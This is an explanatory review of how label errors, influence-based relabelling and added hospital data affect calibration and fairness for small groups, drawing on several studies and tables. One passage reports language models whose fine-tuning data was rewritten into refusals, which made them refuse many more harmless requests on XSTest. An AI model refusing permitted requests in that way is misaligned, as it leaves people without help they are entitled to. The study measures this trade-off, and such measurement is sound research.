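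They first flipped only test labels and left the model unchanged. On the income task, 10% wrong labels changed the measured calibration error by at least 20%. The example above shows how this can happen. If the model is perfectly calibrated, it is right about 90 of the first 100 people. Flipping 10% of the labels makes 9 of those correct predictions look wrong and 1 of the 10 wrong ones look right, so 82 predictions look right. By the same calculation, 174 look right for the other 300 people, so the whole measured error of 3.5 points comes from the test labels.

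They then flipped training labels and kept the test data clean. Flipping even 5% of the labels markedly changed the metrics for small groups. Across the experiments, the percentage change in calibration error was on average 1.5 times as large for the smallest group as for the largest.

A model's calibration can change without changing any of its predictions. A model that perfectly fits data with 5% flipped labels would be 86% confident where it should be 90% confident. It would still predict the same label, so its accuracy would stay the same.

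That loss of confidence doesn't depend on group size, so it can't explain why small groups fared worse. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a small group has too few correctly labelled examples left for the model to learn its patterns. They also suggest that a smaller *proportion* of the majority's labels was wrong, but uniform random flipping gives both groups about the same proportion of wrong labels. Percentage changes also depend on the starting value, so a one-point increase is 100% from 1 point but only 25% from 4.

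Training methods designed for noisy labels didn't solve the problem. Adebayo and colleagues tested three of them on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, with groups created by inverting some of the images. Calibration for the smaller group, which made up 30% of the data, got worse even at low error rates, while calibration for the larger group remained good until about a quarter of the labels were wrong.

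### Errors concentrated in one group

Real label errors are often more common in one group than in others. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) calls this label bias, as distinct from label noise. It could arise if a less experienced radiologist labels most of the scans from one hospital.

*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (Stanley, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) simulated label bias in about 192,000 mammograms. A network had to classify breast tissue as "dense" or "not dense". The images were grouped by the maker of the imaging machine, which a network could identify perfectly. In one group at a time, the researchers changed "dense" to "not dense" for 30% of the patients in the less extreme of the two dense categories. For comparison, they did the same within a random third of the images.

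The table shows the share of dense images in the affected group that the network recognised, judged by correct test labels.

| Group with wrong labels | Share of images | All labels correct | Wrong training labels | Wrong training and validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |
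| Random third | 33.3% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |

With a correctly labelled validation set, the two small groups lost the most accuracy. The random third lost almost none, because the network could not distinguish it from the other images and learned from the correct labels on those images. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports a similar pattern after mislabelling 25% of the positive cases in one group. Accuracy fell significantly only when a model could easily distinguish the groups.

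Comparing the Fujifilm results with and without wrong training labels shows that correcting all the labels would raise the share of dense Fujifilm images that the network recognises by 17.3 points. The true and false positive rates for the other two makers would change by at most 1.2 points, so the correction would be close to a Pareto improvement between groups. Within the Fujifilm group, it would involve a trade-off between classes, because the share of less dense images that the network wrongly classifies as dense would rise from 1.3% to 6.9%.

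The last column shows the danger of wrong validation labels. Stanley and colleagues set the classification threshold so that 10% of the validation images labelled "not dense" were classified as dense. When many of the images labelled "not dense" were really dense, the threshold had to rise to keep that rate at 10%, and the network then missed nearly half of the dense Hologic images. Data attribution has the same weakness, because correct training labels can appear harmful if the validation labels contain the same errors as the training labels.

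### The influence of changing a label

Removing an example z shifts the model's parameters by about (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z, θ). Changing its label has the same effect as removing z and adding z′, which has the same features and the other label. If M is a disparity metric for which lower is better, such as a group's calibration error, then

change in M ≈ (1/n) ∇M(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ [∇L(z, θ) − ∇L(z′, θ)].

A negative result means changing the label should reduce M, and a positive one means the current label helps. Adebayo and colleagues get the same result for two classes by taking the derivative of the training gradient with respect to the label.

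In logistic regression, changing an example's label alters the total gradient more than removing the example does. The example's gradient is (p − y)x, where x is the list of features, y is the label (0 or 1) and p is the predicted probability of label 1. If y = 1 and p = 0.95, removing the example takes away a gradient of −0.05x. Changing its label to 0 takes away −0.05x and also adds 0.95x, for a total change of x, which is 20 times as large. If p is only 0.1, changing the label has about 1.1 times the effect of removal.

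Removing an example that the model already fits well has little effect, but relabelling it can have a large one. A high score doesn't prove that a label is wrong, because giving a correctly labelled record a false label could also reduce the measured calibration error.

### Are the top 50 labels wrong?

To test whether the scores find wrong labels, Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% to 30% of the training labels and ranked the examples by their estimated effect on calibration. They ran this test only with logistic regression, because its Hessian is easy to compute. The table shows what share of the top 50 examples had flipped labels.

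| Ranking | Census | Credit | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of changing the label | 71% | 69% | 82% |
| Influence of removing the example | 47% | 51% | 45% |
| Training loss | 11% | 21% | 15% |

The reported improvement over the alternatives is 10% to 40%. Five other detection methods found between 9% and 31% on the census and credit data.

A random choice would find 10% to 30%, so the alternatives hardly beat chance. This is surprising for training loss. Suppose a model is confident about 100 records and right about 95 of them. Flipping 20% of the labels makes 19 of those 95 labels wrong, while 4 of the 5 records the model gets wrong keep their correct labels. The 23 records whose labels now contradict the model have the highest losses, and 19 of them (83%) are mislabeled.

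Adebayo and colleagues suggest that the loss ranking failed because modern models can memorise wrong labels. That explanation doesn't fit a logistic regression with at most 50 features and many thousands of records. The 69% to 82% is a good result, but the method's lead over the alternatives may be smaller when those work properly.

Results on images are mixed. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, relabelled 20% of the handwritten 9s in a training set as 4s. They then ranked training examples by how much they harmed predictions on misclassified test images. One cut-off flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones.

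The separation was much weaker on chest X-rays, where they had changed 20% of the positive labels to negative. In the example they show, three of the ten most harmful training images had flipped labels. If a fifth of all images had flipped labels, ten images picked at random would include three or more of them about a third of the time. They computed influence only in the network's last layer, which may partly explain the weak separation.

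### Flipping a fifth of the labels

Adebayo and colleagues also tried automatic relabelling. With 20% of the training labels wrong, they flipped the labels of the top 20% of examples and trained the logistic regression for one more epoch. Calibration improved for every group, and most for the smallest. The size of the benefit is unclear because they give no figures for this test, including accuracies, and don't compare it with an extra epoch on the original labels.

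The detection test covered only 50 examples, so it gives little evidence about changing a fifth of the training records, which is about 22,000 for the income task. Lower-ranked examples are probably mislabeled less often.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a method flags 200 labels. The table shows what share of the training labels would be wrong after deleting or flipping the flagged ones.

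| Flagged labels that are really wrong | After deleting | After flipping |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 32% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 20% |
| 80% | 5% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Flipping the flagged labels reduces the number of wrong labels only if more than half of the flagged ones are wrong. Deleting the flagged examples reduces the share of wrong labels as long as their labels are wrong more often than those of randomly chosen examples, but it leaves less data, which may matter more for a small group.

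Real detection methods can be close to that limit. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, asked crowdworkers to check labels that an algorithm had flagged in ten well-known datasets. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. If a dataset with two classes had the same rate, flipping every flagged label would barely reduce the number of wrong labels.

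Even accurate corrections may not noticeably change an overall score. In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026), three detection methods all flagged the same 7,598 of 870,514 apps as possibly mislabeled. Flipping those labels barely changed the AUC. Those labels make up less than 1% of the data, and the test set contains wrong labels too. A benefit to a small group could also go unnoticed unless someone measures that group separately.

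### What the theorem proves

Adebayo and colleagues present a theorem that relabelling one group's problematic training examples cannot raise the expected calibration error on test examples from that group. The proof first uses a known upper limit, which applies when the loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature never falls below some positive number κ:

calibration error ≤ 2√((loss − lowest possible loss)/κ).

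It then relies on a result from *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling*, in which Kong, Shen and Huang relabel harmful training examples instead of discarding them. According to that result, relabelling does not raise the test loss. Because a lower loss lowers the limit on the calibration error, Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the error falls or stays the same.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because an upper limit can fall while the actual value rises. If the limit drops from 0.20 to 0.15, the calibration error could still rise from 0.05 to 0.12. The guarantee about loss also may not apply, because Kong and colleagues choose examples by their influence on loss, while the theorem assumes they are chosen by their influence on calibration.

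Even with a valid proof, the theorem would cover only the targeted group. All groups share the model's parameters, so relabelling one group's examples could worsen calibration for another. The theorem also does not guarantee accuracy, as the perfectly calibrated but useless loan model shows.

### When there are more than two classes

A wrong label has only one possible replacement when there are two classes, but nine when there are ten. Software could score all nine and pick the one with the greatest predicted benefit, but that may not be the true label. For example, if a model does badly on cats, labeling an ambiguous photograph "cat" may improve the score even if the photograph doesn't show a cat.

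A person therefore has to look at the example and decide whether the label is wrong and, if so, which label is right. If the photograph shows two objects from the list, it may be better to allow both labels, and if it shows none, it may be better to delete the example. People make mistakes too, and *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes that relabelling can introduce new errors.

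For records about people, the correct label may be unclear. If the label is a past loan decision, a reviewer can check whether it matches what the lender decided, but that doesn't settle whether the lender should have approved the loan.

### Changing the label, the features or the group

Yao and Liu (2023), in *On the Cause of Unfairness*, extend the influence formula to estimate how a gap between groups would change if a training example had a different label, features or group attribute.

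For labels, z′ is the same record with the other label. Changing the group is harder, because a woman's record with only the word "female" replaced may not resemble a typical man's record. So Yao and Liu train a generative network to turn records from one group into realistic records from the other, while keeping them close to the originals. The original classifier then labels the new record, so any bias it has can carry over.

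They tested this on Adult, COMPAS, CelebA and artificial data by replacing the examples with the highest scores and retraining. Changing labels greatly narrowed the gaps on the real datasets but not on the artificial one, which had no wrong labels. Changing labels worked better on the artificial data after they added label errors to it. This suggests that wrong labels contribute to the gaps in the real data.

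However, a smaller gap doesn't show that the new labels are correct. In Adult, high incomes are more common among men than among women. Falsely labelling some women as high earners would bring the groups' positive prediction rates closer together, so a method that minimises this gap may introduce such errors.

Such a method can also miss useful corrections. Yao and Liu's own analysis shows that correcting a wrong label in the advantaged group lowers that group's error and widens the gap. A score based on the gap would count against this correction even if it harmed no other group. Scoring each group separately would avoid this problem.

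In another test, they flipped labels in the Adult dataset at rates from 15% to 55%, depending on group and income. This raised the demographic parity gap from 16.1 to 49.6 points. Their scores found the wrong labels with high precision, and correcting those labels narrowed the gap. Finding the wrong labels was easier than usual because roughly four in ten labels were wrong.

### Correcting labels by group

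Two recent methods include demographic parity in their criteria for correcting labels. *Fair-OBNC* (2024) ranks labels by how strongly a set of models disagrees with them and by how much changing them would increase parity in the dataset. Models trained on the corrected data had on average 150% more demographic parity than models trained on the noisy labels. *GFLC* (Sulaiman and Roy, 2025) corrects labels using a combination of the model's confidence, the labels of similar records and a reward for parity.

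Both methods suit cases where the groups' true rates are similar but biased labelling has made the rates in the labels differ. If the true rates differ, making the rates in the labels more equal can turn correct labels into wrong ones.

Parikh and colleagues instead measure suspected errors in each group before deciding what to change. Their task is to outline objects, such as skin lesions, in images. They compare each image's label with the prediction of a model that did not train on that image and count the confident disagreements. A group with more disagreements may have worse labels, or the model may be less accurate on that group, so someone still needs to check a sample of images.

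### Rewriting responses in language models

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare rewriting training examples with changing how much they count. They fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on instructions and responses, aiming to make the models decline questions that have no reliable answer. They used influence functions to choose 2.5% of the training examples, then deleted them, doubled their weight or rewrote their responses, and retrained the models.

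Deleting or doubling the chosen examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their responses as refusals consistently made the models decline more unanswerable questions, and rewriting them to encourage answers had the opposite effect. Both kinds of rewriting worked much better on the chosen examples than on random ones, so the scores were useful for choosing examples even though reweighting those examples achieved little.

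Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, on one of the models. The table shows scores on two benchmarks, and higher scores are better. XSTest measures whether a model needlessly refuses harmless requests.

| Change to the training data | Harmful requests | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.516 |
| Most harmful examples deleted | 0.784 | 0.516 |
| Most helpful examples doubled | 0.779 | 0.536 |
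| Most helpful examples rewritten as refusals | 0.880 | 0.252 |
| Random examples rewritten as refusals | 0.795 | 0.504 |

Rewriting gave the largest gain on harmful requests but also the largest loss on harmless ones, so a stronger change to the data can bring a larger trade-off.

Changing a training example's label should also affect a classifier more than deleting or reweighting the example. In the logistic regression case with p = 0.95, changing the label has 20 times the effect of deleting the example or doubling its weight. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) found in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* that relabelling less than 2% of the training data was enough to reverse a two-class model's prediction. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) uses this sensitivity to audit models, changing a few training labels to see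 whether a particular person's prediction depends on them.

A developer can reasonably decide that a language model should decline a question it used to answer, but a clear photograph of a cat has only one correct label. Relabelling it to help another class would teach the classifier something false and take an example away from the cat class. For classifiers, it is safer to use these scores to decide which labels a person should check first.

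## Hospital records: when more data helps some patients and harms others

A hospital can delete, reweight or relabel the records it already has. It can also add records from elsewhere, which is tempting when it has few patients from some groups. A larger dataset usually makes a model more accurate, but the new patients may differ from the hospital's own, which can make it less accurate. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) describe this trade-off in *The Data Addition Dilemma* and find that adding sources can lower both overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst-served group.

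In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) combined four public chest X-ray datasets and tested nine labels. In 43% of cases, a model trained on data from two hospitals had lower worst-group accuracy than a model trained on data from one, even though the test data came from both hospitals. The researchers attribute this to spurious correlations. For instance, if a disease is much more common at one hospital, a model can learn to recognise that hospital's images instead of the disease.

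### Adding 1,000 patients

In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) measured how added data affected each ethnic group. They used eICU, a database of intensive-care stays in the United States, and picked the 12 hospitals with more than 2,000 stays. For each target hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its patients and tested it on 400 others. They then added 1,000 patients, either from the same hospital or from one of the other 11, and retrained the model.

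For Hospital 458, every added source raised accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but accuracy for patients recorded as "Other" fell in almost every case. For Hospital 420, added data raised accuracy overall and for White patients, but sometimes lowered it sharply for Black and "Other" patients. Adding more patients from the target hospital itself generally helped, though it could also harm a group, and there was usually another hospital whose patients helped more.

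The result for Hospital 458 is weaker than it looks. Only 132 of its 2,456 patients are recorded as "Other", so a test set of 400 contains about 20 of them, and one patient changes the group's accuracy by about 5 percentage points. The comparisons also all use the same original model, which may have done well on these few patients by luck.

### Three rules for choosing a source

A hospital that wants to help one group needs to know which source to add before it trains a model on each. Tan and colleagues tested three rules:

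- **Share.** Add the source in which the group makes up the largest proportion of patients.
- **Number.** Add the source with the most patients from the group. To test this, they added only that group's patients and left out everyone else from the source.
- **Similarity.** Add the source whose patients most resemble the target hospital's. They trained a second classifier to tell the two hospitals' patients apart. If it gives the target's patients an average probability of 0.5 of belonging to the target, the two sets are indistinguishable, and a value near 1 means they are very different.

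With logistic regression, none of the three had a statistically significant relationship with the change in a group's accuracy. Some hospitals gained from almost any added data and others from almost none, so the hospital receiving the data mattered more than the hospital supplying it.

These tests could have missed a moderate relationship. With 12 sources for one target hospital, a correlation must exceed about 0.58 to be significant, and noisy accuracies for small groups push correlations towards zero. The results show that the rules are unreliable for a single decision, but a group's share or number may still matter.

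Gradient-boosted trees gave similar results. With an LSTM, a neural network for data collected over time, all three rules did predict the change for Black patients, but not for the other groups. The LSTM also produced some large gains for Black patients at Hospitals 338 and 199. But these hospitals have only 41 and 42 Black patients, so a test set of 400 includes just six or seven.

### Mean discrepancy

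Tan and colleagues found a stronger relationship with what they call mean discrepancy. For a group of n patients, it is the difference between the share the model predicts to be positive and the share that really is:

mean discrepancy = |predicted positives − actual positives| / n.

Suppose a group has 100 patients, of whom 10 die. The table compares a hospital's original model with three alternatives.

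| Model | Predicted deaths | False alarms | Missed deaths | Mean discrepancy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 10 | 2 | 0.08 | 88% |
| With source 1 added | 12 | 5 | 3 | 0.02 | 92% |
| With source 2 added | 10 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 84% |
| Predicts no deaths | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.10 | 90% |

Mean discrepancy is the difference between the number of false alarms and the number of missed deaths, divided by n. The error rate is their sum divided by n, so it is at least as large as the mean discrepancy. A model with a discrepancy of 0.08 is therefore at most 92% accurate.

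On eICU, groups with a larger discrepancy had lower accuracy, and adding a source that reduced the discrepancy tended to raise accuracy in the minority groups. Tan and colleagues therefore propose adding the source that most reduces a group's discrepancy.

Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since both numbers come from the same mistakes. If a model has more false alarms than missed deaths, each false alarm it avoids lowers the discrepancy and raises accuracy by the same amount. Following the rule can also lead to a bad choice, such as source 2 in the table, which has the lowest accuracy but no discrepancy because its false alarms and missed deaths cancel.

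The rule also doesn't save any work, because a hospital can calculate the discrepancy only after training a model with each candidate source and testing it on labelled patients from the group. It could then compare the accuracies directly.

Differences in death rates can't explain every gap in error rates between groups. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) reports very different error rates for Hispanic and Black intensive-care patients, although their death rates were similar (10.3% and 10.9%). The gaps were large for some kinds of patients, such as those with cancer or heart disease.

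Accuracy is a poor measure when deaths are rare. The last model in the table identifies none of the ten patients who die, yet it is more accurate than the original, which identifies eight. In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this problem when predicting deaths in intensive care. Reweighting the training data gave high accuracy and almost no false alarms, but the model typically identified only 15% to 45% of the deaths in each ethnic group, compared with roughly 70% to 96% for the original model.

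### Recalibrating after adding data

Tan and colleagues also tried recalibrating the trained models. They held out 200 patients to fit a curve that converts each predicted probability into a corrected one. The curve never decreases, so it keeps patients in the same order of risk, apart from ties.

The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst added source.

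| Group | Recalibrated? | Best source | Median source | Worst source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | No | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| Black | Yes | +3.4 | +1.5 | −5.9 |
| Other | No | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 |
| Other | Yes | +8.7 | +0.1 | −13.0 |
| White | No | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 |
| White | Yes | +2.8 | +2.2 | +1.2 |

They conclude that combining added data with recalibration gives the highest gains in the best case and smaller losses in the worst, but the worst-case losses shrank only for White patients. For Black and "Other" patients, recalibration made the worst case worse, and for Black patients it also reduced the best gain. A likely reason is that the same recalibration curve was used for all patients. At most of the hospitals the large majority of patients are White, so the curve mainly fits them.

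The paper also concludes that choosing a good source matters more than recalibration, because the best source without recalibration nearly always beat the worst source with it. This comparison favors source choice, since the best of 12 results would beat the worst even if they differed only by chance. A hospital that must choose a source in advance can expect a gain closer to the median, which is about one point.

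### Emergency, elective and urgent admissions

Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment on MIMIC-IV, a database from one Boston hospital, with models that predicted whether patients would die in hospital. They treated emergency, elective and urgent admissions as three separate sources.

The column headings in the paper's results table seem to be shifted by one. As printed, adding elective patients to the urgent ones raised overall accuracy by 0.9 points while no group gained more than 0.7, which is impossible because the overall change is an average of the groups' changes, weighted by their shares. If the first column is overall accuracy and the groups follow in order, this weighted average matches the overall change to within 0.1 points in all nine combinations. Two other tables in the paper also assign the numbers to groups this way.

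The table below uses the corrected headings for six of the nine combinations, with changes in percentage points.

| Tested on | Added | Overall | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Elective | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.3 | +1.0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Emergency | Emergency | +0.2 | −1.0 | −0.4 | +2.0 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Emergency | Urgent | −0.1 | −2.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
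| Urgent | Elective | +0.7 | −0.1 | −1.1 | +0.7 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| Urgent | Emergency | +0.5 | −4.2 | −1.8 | +0.7 | +1.6 | −0.1 |
| Urgent | Urgent | +0.2 | −1.2 | +1.8 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.4 |

Tan and colleagues write that adding elective patients to the urgent ones harmed Black and Hispanic patients, but with the correction, the groups for which accuracy fell were Asian and Black patients.

In all nine combinations at least one group lost accuracy, so none was a Pareto improvement as measured. But many of the changes are too small to mean much. The urgent category has 12 Asian, 17 Black and 16 Hispanic patients, so even the largest drop, 4.2 points for Asian patients, amounts to less than one person. The category has only 746 patients in total, too few to supply 1,000 for training and 400 for testing without reusing some.

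### Changing a group's share of the data

In Tan and colleagues' main experiment, adding patients changed both the size of the dataset and its mix. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Invariance and Allocation*, kept the size fixed and changed only the mix. For each attribute, such as sex, they split the data into two groups and built 11 training sets, with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained nine models on each set.

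They started with networks that had already learned the task from a random sample, then trained either the last layer or the whole network further on each mix. They fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy as its share of the mix rose. The table shows the slope, averaged over the two groups, as the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the share goes from 0% to 100%. Accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

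| Task | Attribute | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, chest X-rays | Age | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| | Race | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| | Portable or fixed scanner | +1.4 | +2.6 |
| Malignant skin lesions | Place on the body | +1.0 | +8.2 |
| | Source of the image | +2.0 | +12.9 |
| | Random split | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| Toxic online comments | Mentions sexual orientation | 0 | +9.4 |

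The X-rays come from MIMIC-CXR and the skin images from HAM10000. A model trained further on X-rays of only younger patients did about as well on older patients as a model trained further on X-rays of only older patients. By contrast, a skin-lesion model whose further training included no images from one source did far worse on that source. The random split should have no effect, so its result of −1.0 points shows roughly how large the noise is.

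Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations for these differences: that the groups that gained most were rare in the original training data, had low initial accuracy, or had very unequal classes. None of these factors was consistently related to the effect across the datasets.

Reweighting patients to balance one attribute can also make a model less fair on that attribute or on another. *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models* describes a model that was roughly fair between patients who spoke English and those who didn't. After the researchers reweighted patients by language, the ratio between the groups' true positive rates went from 0.91 to 1.35, where 1 means equal. Reweighting by a measure of neighbourhood deprivation worsened the gaps between racial groups.

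### The latent separation hypothesis

Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share of the training data matters when the network represents the two groups differently. The layers before the last one turn each image into a list of numbers, called the image's representation. If sick men and sick women have similar representations, and healthy men and healthy women do too, the last layer can learn the same thing from examples of either sex. If the representations differ, it needs examples of both.

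They measure the difference with the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For a number sorted into ranges, it is

½ Σ |p − q|,

where p and q are the two groups' shares in each range. If 50%, 30% and 20% of sick men have low, middle and high values, and the figures for sick women are 40%, 30% and 30%, the distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1.

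The first test of the idea used handwritten digits coloured red or green, with a network that had to tell odd digits from even ones. The representations of red and green digits were about as close as those of two random halves of the data, and changing the share of each colour had almost no effect on accuracy. The representations of digits below 5 and of digits 5 and above were about twice as far apart, and accuracy on either set dropped sharply when that set was left out of the further training.

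### What the theorem proves

Let ε be an upper limit on the distance between two groups' representations for each true label. Take two models with the same representations but different last layers. Alloula and colleagues prove that, for either group,

difference in group accuracy ≤ 2ε + difference in overall accuracy.

The last layer gives each representation a label, so the representations it labels "sick" form a fixed set. The share of sick women whose representations fall in that set differs from the share for all sick patients by at most ε, and the same holds for healthy patients. Each model's accuracy on women is therefore within ε of its overall accuracy, so the gap between two models' accuracies on women is at most 2ε larger than the gap between their overall accuracies. With ε = 0.03 and overall accuracies of 80% and 81%, the two models' accuracies on women can differ by at most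 7 points.

The theorem assumes that both models use the same representations and are tested on the same population. It also assumes that their training data differ only in the groups' shares, but the proof never uses this assumption. The limit holds for any two last layers, even if one was trained on wrong labels, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a group's share. It is also only an upper bound, so a large ε allows a large effect but doesn't imply one.

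In practice the limit is loose. For most attributes it was between 0 and 25 points, while the measured effects of retraining the last layer were at most about 2 points. For skin lesions the limit was always above 50 points, even for random splits, probably because the test set of 1,000 images was too small to estimate the distances well.

The theorem also needs the distance between whole representations, whereas Alloula and colleagues calculate the distance for each number in the representation separately and average the results. Suppose half of the men have the representation (0, 0) and half (1, 1), while half of the women have (0, 1) and half (1, 0). Each number on its own has the same distribution in both groups, so the measured distance is 0, although the true distance is 1.

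### How well separation predicted the effect

Separation predicted the effects better than the theorem requires. On all three real datasets, attributes with greater separation had significantly steeper slopes, whether the researchers retrained the last layer or the whole network. With two large models pre-trained on chest X-rays, the correlations were between 0.60 and 0.95. Separation also correctly predicted that balancing X-ray views would matter more than balancing sex or race. An even mix of views raised accuracy by over 2 points compared with training on only one view.

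Alloula and colleagues also tested whether separation between groups causes the effect. They trained a network with a penalty on the distance between groups, which reduced that distance by 13%. The average slope fell from 1.0 point to zero, but overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the penalty did not produce a better model.

Class balance may instead explain some of the correlation. Of the comments that mention sexual orientation, 26% are toxic, compared with 11% of the others, so changing the mix of groups also changes the mix of classes. On the comments dataset, the correlation between class imbalance and the effect was 0.95 in magnitude. But class balance can't explain everything, because skin lesions are malignant about equally often on the trunk (16%) and the limbs (17%), yet the slope for place on the body was 8.2 points when the whole network was retrained.

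### What an average over patients can hide

Both studies retrain their models, so their results avoid the approximations in influence functions and include interactions between patients. But each experiment gives only one number per group for a whole set of patients. Suppose a source contains 400 patients who together raise accuracy for Black patients by 3 points and 600 who together lower it by 2. If these effects add up, using the whole source raises accuracy by 1 point, while a hospital that could pick out the 400 would gain 3. Another source might also raise accuracy by 1 point because all of its patients help a little. The experiment would give the same number for both sources, but selecting patients is worthwhile only for the first.

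Similarly, a flat line in Alloula and colleagues' experiments shows that replacing random older patients with random younger ones doesn't change accuracy. Some X-rays in both age groups may still be very helpful, and others, such as those with wrong labels, may be harmful.

Averages over *test* patients can hide differences too. Al Noman and colleagues trained a network on MIMIC-IV, then retrained its last layers on equal numbers of patients from each of 30 combinations of ethnicity, sex and insurance. The retrained model identified 80.5% of deaths among Black patients. Among Black women, it identified 17 of 18 deaths for those with Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people, but only two of five for those in the "Other" insurance category. Five deaths are too few to establish a gap, but an influence vector with a single entry for all Black patients could not reveal such a gap.

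### Attribution for individual patients

Researchers have applied per-example attribution to hospital records, as Koh and Liang did with diabetic patients, but mostly to describe models rather than to change their training data. The closest case to Tan and colleagues' is *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2020), by Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues. They trained a logistic regression to predict deaths in MIMIC-III, an earlier intensive-care database, used influence functions to estimate how training patients affected the loss on each test patient, and added up the scores by ethnicity. The table shows the averages and standard deviations, where positive numbers mean helpful influence.

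| Test patients | Influence of White training patients | Influence of Black training patients |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.29 ± 2.40 | 0.71 ± 1.40 |
| Black | 0.48 ± 1.39 | 0.44 ± 2.19 |

On average, both groups of training patients helped both groups of test patients, and Black training patients helped White test patients more than White training patients did. But the averages don't show how much the effects varied. The standard deviations are two to eight times as large as the averages, which suggests that each group also harmed many test patients.

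The study aimed to see how privacy protection changes these influences. Strong protection limits how much a model can learn from any one patient, and it reduced the average influence of Black training patients on Black test patients from 0.44 to 0.12. The usual gaps between groups hardly changed, probably because the model now performed poorly for everyone. Suriyakumar and colleagues did not remove or reweight any patients to test the influence scores.

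Other medical studies have scored patients for a different purpose. *Data valuation for medical imaging using Shapley value* scores chest X-rays by their contribution to overall accuracy in detecting pneumonia, and *Data analysis with Shapley values for automatic subject selection* scores participants in Alzheimer's research in a similar way. In one experiment, *Data Shapley* (2019) values 146 groups of patients, defined by age, sex and race, instead of individual patients.

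*A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) comes closer to an influence vector by giving each record in a dataset of Indian liver patients separate Shapley values for accuracy and fairness. In its data selection tests, keeping the 80% of records with the highest ordinary data values generally made models less fair.

No published study appears to have estimated how each intensive-care patient in the training data affects a model's accuracy for every ethnic group, then removed or reweighted patients accordingly and retrained the model. Tan and colleagues' experiment would be a good place to start because it uses logistic regression, on which influence functions work best, and a model with 2,000 training patients is quick to retrain. Finding enough test patients would be harder, because a test set of 400 may include only about 20 people from a small group.
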